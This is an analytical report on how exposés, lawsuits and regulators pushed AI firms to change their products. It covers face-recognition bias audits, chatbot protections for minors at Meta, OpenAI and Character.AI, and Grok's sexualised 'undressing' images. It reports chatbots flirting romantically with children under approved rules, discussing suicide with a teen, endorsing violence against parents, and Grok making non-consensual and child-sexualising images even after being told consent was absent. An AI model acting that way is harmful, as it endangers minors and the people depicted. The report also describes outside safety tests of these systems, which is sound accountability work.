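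Kairos, which the study had not named, wrote that face recognition companies had a responsibility to respond to the research. Six months after the study, its product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. This is a weaker spillover effect than Johnson found among employers near publicised workplaces, although Kairos may have improved from an even worse starting point.

Amazon's cloud division called the follow-up paper and its press coverage misleading in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Amazon also told VentureBeat that the researchers had not made clear what confidence threshold they used, and that its own tests of an updated version had found no difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. The update dated from November 2018, after the retest but before the results came out. Both objections may be fair,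 but neither contradicts the finding that in August Amazon was selling a product with a 31 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women when the customer set no threshold.

### Whether the companies would have improved anyway

IBM's case is the best evidence for the rival explanation of ordinary product development. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If so, work began in mid-2017, well before the private notice. But Puri also said that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly and had tested the model against her benchmark. The audit probably had more influence on what IBM checked and when it released the model than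 on whether it built one.

The evidence that the audit had an effect is stronger for Microsoft. Its update was released more than four months after publication, focused on the fault the audit had identified, and came with an announcement that linked to Gender Shades. Megvii released its update at almost the same time, but there is no comparable statement about its motives.

Errors fell most for darker women and hardly at all for lighter men, but this pattern adds little to the evidence. The error rate for lighter men was already close to zero, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the other groups.

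Comparing the named firms with Amazon and Kairos should help, but nobody had tested those two in 2017. The effect of naming would be

(change at named firms) − (change at unnamed firms),

and the second term is missing. It is possible, however, to work out how large it would have to be for naming to have made no difference. The three named firms improved by an average of 22.5 percentage points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have needed an error rate of about 54 per cent for darker women in 2017, and Kairos about 45 per cent. The first figure is worse than tossing a coin. Such rates are possible, because software that labels most dark-skinned women as men will do worse than chance on them. Two of the audited products did have error rates of almost 47 per cent for women with the very darkest skin. But for the whole subgroup this seems unlikely, and the named firms very probably did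 improve more than the others.

This difference does not show that naming the companies caused the improvement. The original three were large players in the market with public demonstrations of their software, whereas the researchers chose Amazon and Kairos later, for different reasons. Five firms are also too few for differences in their release schedules to average out. Amazon had also faced publicity, since the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been campaigning against its sales to police. Pressure over police use had evidently not closed the gap in its gender classifier by August 2018, which suggests that publicity works best on the specific fault it describes.

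A third explanation is that the companies tuned their products to a test they knew was coming, which raised their scores without improving the products much. The researchers had not given any company the benchmark before the retest, but the paper described it well enough for others to reconstruct it from parliamentary websites, and IBM had built its own version. Official portraits are also easier to classify than ordinary photographs because the lighting is even and the faces are neutral or smiling. Testing whether the improvement was general required a different set of pictures.

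### Other tasks and other harms

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues compiled a new benchmark of celebrity photographs and used it to test commercial products on several tasks. The gaps between groups were smaller on gender classification, which the earlier audits had publicised, but still large on other tasks.

The smaller gaps on new photographs are evidence that the companies did more than tune their systems to photographs of parliamentarians. The larger gaps on other tasks suggest that the companies fixed what the auditors had measured and did much less about the rest. But gender classification may also be easier to get right, because it has only two possible answers. Without pre-2018 results on the other tasks, it is hard to say how much of the contrast is due to the audits.

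The AI Incident Database's entry on *Megvii* lists a November 2018 report of racial disparities in emotion detection by Megvii and Microsoft. Both companies had updated their gender classifiers less than five months earlier. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms, representing most of the industry, could tell whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

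Amazon's defence also centred on the distinction between facial analysis, which assigns attributes such as gender to a face, and facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person's. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, told FedScoop that facial analysis results cannot show how accurate facial recognition is, for the police or anyone else. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that nearly all coverage of the follow-up confused the two. Buolamwini answered, in a post quoted by WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, that companies should check every system that analyses faces, and that bias in one product casts doubt on a company's others.

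Wood was right about the logic, and the later government tests supported Buolamwini's suspicion. But the distinction between gender classification and face recognition matters more for targeting than either side's use of it suggests. A wrong gender label can insult someone or distort a shop's customer statistics, while a false match can put somebody in jail. Police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him, and a better gender classifier would not have helped him. The audit used gender classification largely because its results were easy to measure, and the firms responded by fixing it.

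The audit also covered only companies whose products outsiders could test. It left out Google because the company offered no public gender classifier in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini revisited their study in 2023 and warned that narrow audits can lead companies to overfit to the groups, tasks and firms the auditors chose, although they also thought a narrow scope makes an audit more effective.

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of a million photographs meant to help researchers make face recognition fairer, and cited Gender Shades as a reason. According to Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them. NBC revealed this in March. Criticism about accuracy had encouraged the company to collect more dark-skinned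 faces, but doing so compromised those people's privacy.

### From better accuracy to withdrawal

IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all later restricted or abandoned some of their face recognition business. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group Buolamwini founded, links their commitments on police sales to the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 and to growing opposition to biometric surveillance. Several legislatures had already acted by then. Buolamwini told the Massachusetts committee in 2019 that San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had banned government use that year, and that California had suspended face recognition on police body cameras for three years. These laws mainly bound public agencies, so they reduced the market for the software without forbidding companies to make it.

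IBM had begun to withdraw before the protests, so they explain the timing of its announcement better than the decision to leave. In September 2019, six months after the Flickr exposé, it quietly removed face detection from its public service. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told US senators in a letter that IBM was leaving the face recognition business. Rivero traces the decision partly to Gender Shades, and the sequence of events makes that plausible, but in the letter Krishna objected to mass surveillance, racial profiling and rights violations, which more accurate software could make worse. IBM also had less business to lose than Microsoft and Amazon, which had more face recognition customers.

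IBM's exit from face recognition was incomplete. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for the UK's Home Office, including facial matching. IBM maintained that it had given up general-purpose face recognition and still opposed mass surveillance, so it did not consider the contract a breach of its promise.

The 2020 protests deserve most of the credit for Amazon's pause on police use of its face recognition. Gender Shades had given Amazon's critics evidence, and a group of shareholders cited the study when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police. Employees protested in 2018, and AI researchers wrote an open letter in 2019. Amazon still kept selling to police for more than 16 months after the follow-up study named it. In June 2020, it announced a one-year pause that applied only to police use.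 Reuters reported in May 2021 that Amazon had extended the pause until further notice, so it outlasted the height of the protests.

In June 2020 Microsoft repeated that it would not sell face recognition to US police until Congress had regulated the technology, which left it free to resume sales once there was a law. It later went further with gender classification, announcing that it would retire the feature in 2023, along with tools for inferring emotion, age and other attributes. Microsoft had already cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5 per cent, so the kind of inaccuracy the audit had exposed cannot have been the main reason. The company no longer wanted to offer a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" such things from a face. Gender Shades helped start the argument that led to this decision, but its own criticism was that the software worked badly for some people,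 and a company could accept that criticism and keep selling the software.

The original test is now hard to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing the parliamentary portraits because European data protection law covers many of them, and neither IBM nor Microsoft still offers the feature that the auditors tested. The August 2018 retest remains the best evidence of what the named companies fixed, though it came only two to six months after the companies' updates.

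## Chatbots and minors in the United States

In 2025 Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI restricted how their chatbots talk to teenagers after press exposés, lawsuits over suicides and letters from officials. No federal law dealt specifically with chatbots and children, but the legal threat was still serious because families could sue under product liability law and state attorneys general could sue under consumer protection law.

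Publicity and litigation are hard to separate in these cases. Parents who sue a developer often quote their child's conversations with the chatbot in the complaint, so the lawsuit itself publicizes what the chatbot said. Meta's case is the easiest to interpret because it began with a leaked document rather than a lawsuit.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the story as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. A chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child was a masterpiece, but could not describe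 a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta made its first change before the story appeared. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and role-play romance with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The prospect of publicity was enough to prompt the deletion, as it was to make some Slovenian businesses pay their tax debts before the first list came out. But deleting a passage takes little effort and does not in itself change how a chatbot behaves. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company would not release the new version.

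Milder warnings had achieved less. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ed Markey complained that Meta had disregarded his 2023 request about chatbots and young people. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, yet months later the company's rules still allowed them to engage in romance with children. Reuters added proof that senior staff had approved such conduct in writing, which made it much harder to blame on unpredictable software.

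Officials responded quickly. On 15 August Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in the subcommittee he chaired. In a letter reproduced in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), he demanded every draft of the rules, and records of who had changed them and when, by 19 September. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the group, distinguished between an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, and managers who authorise the behaviour. The group's letter combined shaming with a legal threat. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* quotes its claim that companies which benefit from children's engagement have "a legal obligation to them as consumers".

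On 29 August, 15 days after the exposé, Meta announced temporary safeguards that it had already begun to introduce. *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* (Singh, 2025) says the company was training its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. It also limited teenagers' access to some AI characters, which are chatbots with an invented personality. Reuters was not solely responsible for the safeguards, which also covered a problem reported by the *Washington Post*. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* describes the newspaper's report that Meta's chatbots had coached teenage accounts towards suicide.

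In October 2025 Meta promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to switch off one-to-one chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see which topics their children discussed. Meta planned to introduce these tools on Instagram early in 2026. On 23 January 2026 it announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready.

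Meta cited parents' concerns for its October decision, and in January it said that it was building a better version of the characters. It did not attribute either decision to Reuters or to officials. The January announcement came shortly before a trial in New Mexico, where the attorney general accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation, so legal caution may also have affected the timing.

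### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The national press published extracts from the conversations the same day.

OpenAI also responded that day, referring to recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises, without naming Raine. It admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would soon introduce parental controls. On 2 September it set out a timetable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a 120-day plan to let parents link their account to a teenager's, adjust the rules for the chatbot's behaviour and switch off its memory. OpenAI released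 the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit.

That is fast for a new feature in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI may have started work on it before the lawsuit, as IBM had with its face classifier before Gender Shades. If so, the lawsuit mainly affected the release date.

The controls worked only if a parent set them up and a teenager agreed to the link. OpenAI later added protections that did not require a parent. In January 2026 it said it would use a machine learning model to estimate users' ages and put those who seemed to be minors into an under-18 mode. On 18 August 2026, almost a year after the Raine suit, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17.

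### Character.AI and the end of open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to those that others have made. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The suit received national coverage, and within a day of its filing Character.AI announced stricter filtering for minors and a reminder after an hour of use.

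More lawsuits followed. KnowTechie describes one in which a character allegedly told a teenager that killing his parents was acceptable if they restricted his screen time. In December 2024, days after that suit, the company announced a separate model for users under 18 and promised parental controls.

Even with these measures, the new model for teenagers still allowed a great deal of what Character.AI had promised to filter. In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults posing as children spent 50 hours talking to the company's chatbots. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or one every four and a half minutes. The testers chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so the figure is not an estimate of what a typical teenager would see.

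On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the measures "extraordinary steps for our company" and more conservative than those of its peers.

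| Developer | First major exposure | Days to first promise | Days to first new safeguards | Days to the broadest change | Whom or what the company cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Reuters, 14 August 2025 | 15 | 15 (start of release) | 162 (halt to AI characters announced) | Parents, a new version of the product |
| OpenAI | Raine suit, 26 August 2025 | 0 | 34 | 357 (ChatGPT for Teens) | People in crisis |
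| Character.AI | Garcia suit, 22 October 2024 | Within 1 | About 51 (model for teenagers) | 399 (open-ended chat ended) | News reports, regulators |

All three companies made a promise within about two weeks, but the broadest changes took between five and thirteen months. The early measures were cheap and drove away few users. Courts, regulators and legislators were all involved by the time the companies made the later changes. This pattern is consistent with the idea that publicity alone can obtain cheap changes but expensive ones require legal threats, although three companies are too few to establish it.

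### Publicity, regulators and the California law

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Meta and five other companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. These orders require a company to provide information but not to change its product. They still increase the legal threat, because the answers may lead to an enforcement case.

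The FTC's orders could not have caused the earliest promises, because Meta had announced its temporary safeguards 13 days before the orders and OpenAI had already promised parental controls. The orders may have influenced later announcements. Parisi (2025), in *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*, connects them to Meta's October announcement, which came 36 days after the orders. Character.AI's announcement came 48 days after the orders, and the company cited regulators.

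California's governor signed the state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Operators must have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's narrower law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

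Neither law forbids teenagers from chatting with AI characters, so neither required what Character.AI and Meta did. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. But the companies could expect other attempts to restrict minors' access. On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Hawley and a Democratic colleague introduced a federal bill to ban AI companions for minors.

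SB 243 creates a lasting legal risk for companies that drop crisis referrals or break reminders, but not for those that let teenagers back into open-ended chat. Under the cost model, reminders should therefore outlast the scandal more reliably than bans on open-ended chat for teenagers. The law also gives companies only a weak incentive to find out which users are minors, because its duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age.

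Litigation probably mattered most at Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge had allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, which exposed a small company to claims it might be unable to pay. The American Bazaar reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises. The best evidence that publicity mattered is that Meta deleted its rules before any senator or attorney general had written about them. Even then, Meta's lawyers could easily foresee how officials would react to such a document.

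### What testers found in ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched its teenage mode. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, states that the tests used more than 4,000 prompts.

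| What was tested | Result after the launch |
|---|---|
| Explicit sexual role-play | ChatGPT refused, as advertised |
| Referral to crisis services when a conversation warranted it | Missed more than one in four |
| Five severe harms, each with a 95 per cent pass mark | Below the mark on three |
| Alerts to parents from new linked accounts | None, on more than a dozen accounts |
| Minors registered as adults | Never moved to the teenage mode |

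The Institute found that some protections were worse than before the launch. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that teenagers should not use it for now (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

The failure of the parental alerts matters most for the Raine case, because alerting parents was part of OpenAI's response to it. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on the new accounts, but their supposed parents received no alerts. A dozen or so accounts is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a reliable system. If each account had even a one-in-five chance of triggering an alert, all thirteen would fail to trigger one only about 5 per cent of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations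 about sensitive topics, so the Institute infers that the system responds more to an account's history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who first mentions suicide during a sudden crisis would be the least likely to trigger an alert.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds for unrelated reasons, and without a control group the Institute could not separate the effect of such changes from that of the teenage mode. Its prompts focused on dangerous situations, so the one-in-four figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The Institute takes money from the AI industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, which would if anything give it a reason to be lenient.

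California's SB 243 was already in force during these tests. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under that law, OpenAI had to maintain a crisis procedure, but having one does not guarantee that it works in three out of four cases.

### Which children the changes reached

Determining users' ages is the main difficulty. A restriction for teenagers does not protect those who gave a false date of birth, so both Meta and OpenAI try to estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's model uses how old the account is, when the person is active and what they talk about. The Institute tested it over many days with accounts registered to adults. ChatGPT did not switch to the teenage mode even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

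A company can make its age estimates stricter, but then it restricts more adults. Suppose that minors use 100 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults (an invented figure, like the others here). A model that catches 80 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults would restrict 80 minors and 45 adults. If the company adjusts the model to catch 95 per cent of the minors, and it then wrongly flags 15 per cent of the adults, it would restrict 95 minors and 135 adults, so most of the people restricted would be adults. OpenAI lets adults correct such mistakes by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, but they give up some privacy to do so.

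Meta halted its AI characters but left its main assistant available to teenagers, with default protections. The rules Reuters exposed had covered both, and Common Sense Media found that Meta AI's safety systems failed vulnerable teenagers in every way of using it, including direct messages to the assistant. Meta removed the feature most closely associated with romance and kept the one with wider uses. That is sensible if the assistant's new protections work, but they are harder to check than the removal of a feature. In October 2026, almost 14 months after the exposé, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that parents using Meta's standalone AI app would see the topics their children asked about but not the conversations.

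Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat also affected teenagers who were not in danger, such as those who used the app to write fiction or practise a language. ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* argues against uniform restrictions because most young people have positive experiences with chatbots and problems are concentrated among a minority. It cites a study of nearly a thousand people in which heavier daily use of ChatGPT was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. This correlation does not show whether the chatbot makes people lonely or lonely people use it more. The argument supports limits on heavy use, but a company that cannot reliably identify users at risk may still find a ban safer.

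Some of the teenagers who left Character.AI may have moved to smaller companion apps. The attorneys general had tried to prevent this by writing to the whole industry. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025) lists 13 recipients of the letter, including Chai AI, Nomi AI, Replika and Replika's developer, Luka. Reporters and senators gave these apps far less attention than Meta. Their developers had less reputation to lose and stood to gain users who left Character.AI.

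### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accused the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust, misleading the public about its safety, and letting it give dangerous medical advice and encourage suicide and violence. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI.

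OpenAI's earlier changes had evidently not satisfied the states suing it. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before ChatGPT for Teens. The states answered that the new version might be no safer. The Institute's results, published a week earlier, give the states more recent evidence, although a laboratory test does not prove that a child was harmed.

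The attorneys general suing OpenAI are a fairly small group, mostly from one party. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs had filed dozens of suits. OpenAI replied that no system could be perfect and that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Its objection to being singled out is fair, because teenagers can find similar chatbots elsewhere and a judgment against OpenAI would not bind their developers, though a company that has already paid for safeguards also has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for them.

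Meta's social media case suggests what the states hope to gain. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenage addiction to social media. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to follow. The states can enforce a settlement, whereas Meta could withdraw its temporary chatbot safeguards of August 2025 at any time. But the settlement came almost three years after the states sued, while Meta announced the safeguards in 15 days.

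### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the company blamed high costs and potential litigation. Its restrictions on teenagers may also have reduced its income, but there is no good way to separate that effect from the cost of running the service or defending the lawsuits. Van Erp's warning that a ruined firm cannot pay for improvements applies here.

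The bankruptcy created a new danger for the same children, because the conversations in which teenagers had confided in the chatbots were now among the assets for sale. According to a filing by state attorneys general, recounted in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), one character posing as a therapist had promised testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay private. Two days after the bankruptcy petition, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. By November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of users' data on the proposed terms.

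The auction, scheduled for 1 December 2026, would include the company's AI models and training data as well as the conversations. Jones urged the court to pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built the models, because the company may have had no legal right to collect or use the data behind them. The ban on open-ended chat for teenagers began as a company policy, and a new owner could drop it unless a court order, settlement or new law prevents this.

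## Grok's undressing images in the UK and the EU

Grok is a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it through its own app and website or on the social network X, where it answers questions privately and replies in public when a user mentions its account. xAI has owned X since March 2025, and both became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs. Grok would alter a picture of a stranger to show her in a bikini or underwear, sometimes in a sexual pose, and post the result publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The evidence was public from the start, whereas the Meta scandal had started with a leaked document and the OpenAI scandal with a lawsuit.

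The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days and that about 23,000 images showed children in a sexualised way, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The group based its estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats the figure for children as a minimum and calls the images child sexual abuse material. But that figure rests on only about a hundred images in the sample, so the true number could be lower, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition. The sample also doesn't show how many of the adults had consented, though the number of images would still be very large even if the estimates were far too high.

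### From the first complaints to X's new limits

| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What X did |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | | Warned users not to request illegal images |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X; the European Commission called the images illegal | |
| 6 January | Liz Kendall condemned the images | |
| 8 January | Keir Starmer condemned them; the Commission told X to keep its documents | |
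| 9 January | Kendall said she would support Ofcom if it blocked X | Answered Ofcom; limited the public account's image tools to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened an investigation | |
| 14 January | California opened an investigation | Stopped the public account from undressing real people |
| 26 January | The Commission opened an investigation | |

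X initially blamed its users. *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (*Indonesia Tribune*, 2026) quotes a statement in which X threatened anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content with the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X did not promise in the statement to change Grok.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. The next day Kendall, the technology secretary, called the images "absolutely appalling". On 8 January Starmer, the prime minister, called them "disgraceful" and "disgusting", and said Ofcom had his full support to act.

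On 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, X restricted image generation and editing by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The company could now link each request to a payment card, but subscribers could still undress people in images. Starmer's office called the change insulting to victims because it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The restriction cost X little and may have brought in subscriptions, which makes it a good example of the cheap gestures van Erp describes in research on symbolic compliance.

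Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January. Kendall told Parliament the same day that the government would bring into force a new offence of creating intimate images, and Starmer warned that X could lose the right to regulate itself. On 14 January Starmer told the House of Commons he had been informed that morning that X was acting to comply fully with UK law. Later that day X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would limit the generation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

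X introduced the new limits nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Starmer's remark is the best evidence that pressure from the UK contributed, because it suggests that the company had discussed its plans with British officials. But Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on the same day as X's new limits. X did not say which of these actions had persuaded it.

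Blocking Grok was the least targeted response, because it also stopped people from using the chatbot for homework or translation. The Philippines announced a block shortly after Indonesia and Malaysia did. All three countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

### What the law already covered

Ofcom was enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023, whose duties on illegal content had applied since March 2025. The Act requires social networks to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to reassess it before significantly changing the service. They must also take proportionate steps to prevent users from seeing the most serious kinds, which include intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. They must remove such content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever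 is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

A binding rule therefore already covered the spread of these images on X, and the ministers' condemnations were backed by a serious legal threat. The law had a gap, however, for images that Grok made elsewhere. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

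- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- the chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. Suppose somebody uses the Grok app to make a picture of a colleague in underwear, and Grok does so without searching the web. If the user keeps the picture private, the Act's duties on illegal content do not apply. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, but that duty keeps children from seeing it and does not protect the colleague. X's duties apply only once somebody posts the picture on X.

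For this reason, Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It investigated X but not xAI, although it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

Criminal law had a similar gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, even if AI had made the image, but creating one was not. Parliament had passed a law against creating them in 2025, but the government did not bring it into force until 6 February 2026. Possessing a sexual image of a child was illegal throughout, whether or not AI had generated it.

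Data protection law offered a way around the gap because it applies wherever a company processes personal data. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. According to Ofcom, the investigation covers how Grok was developed and deployed, including whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from people's data.

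The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. The European Commission's press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that X had to send the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that critically affect the platform's risks.

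Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok, and that one classed the dissemination of child sexual abuse material as low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way. If she is right, X breached an existing duty, and the Commission did not need to wait for a scandal to act. The Commission had sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to a fuller copy of the press release published by IT-Online, but the request did not prevent the scandal three months later.

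### The Reuters retest

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok after X announced its new limits. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked the chatbot to make the pictures sexually provocative or humiliating. They told it the person pictured had not consented. The full results are in the *Irish Examiner*'s copy of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

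| Test | Requests | Fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. The warnings make these results especially damaging to xAI, because a chatbot usually cannot determine whether someone in a photograph has consented, but here the user had stated that the person had not.

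The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of improvement. If Grok's underlying rate had not changed, two samples of this size would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The reporters may also have made different requests in the two rounds. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything in between.

Grok failed to fulfil 24 requests across both rounds, but in only seven cases did it return a message calling the request inappropriate. In the other cases it returned an error message, did not respond, or made pictures of different people. A safeguard may have caused some of these failures, but Reuters could not always establish the reason.

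The reporters made identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None of the three produced any images, and they typically responded with a warning about consent. This comparison undermines X's early attempt to hold users alone responsible, because the other developers had built safeguards that blocked these requests.

Grok's public account had improved much more than the private chatbot. Reuters found that the account was no longer producing the earlier flood of sexualised images. The second round of tests began five days after the reporters first asked X and xAI for comment, so the companies knew about the fault but had not fixed it. Meta had deleted its rules allowing romantic chats with children after Reuters sent it questions, but xAI repeatedly replied to the reporters with the phrase "Legacy Media Lies".

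The Reuters results show that Grok still did in private much of what had caused the public outrage. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and Grok did not produce them, so the results do not measure how often it would have made the most explicit pictures. Some of the images may also have been legal where the reporters made them.

### Changes on X, in the app and by country

| Where people used Grok | Change | Pressure just before it | Later evidence |
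|---|---|---|---|
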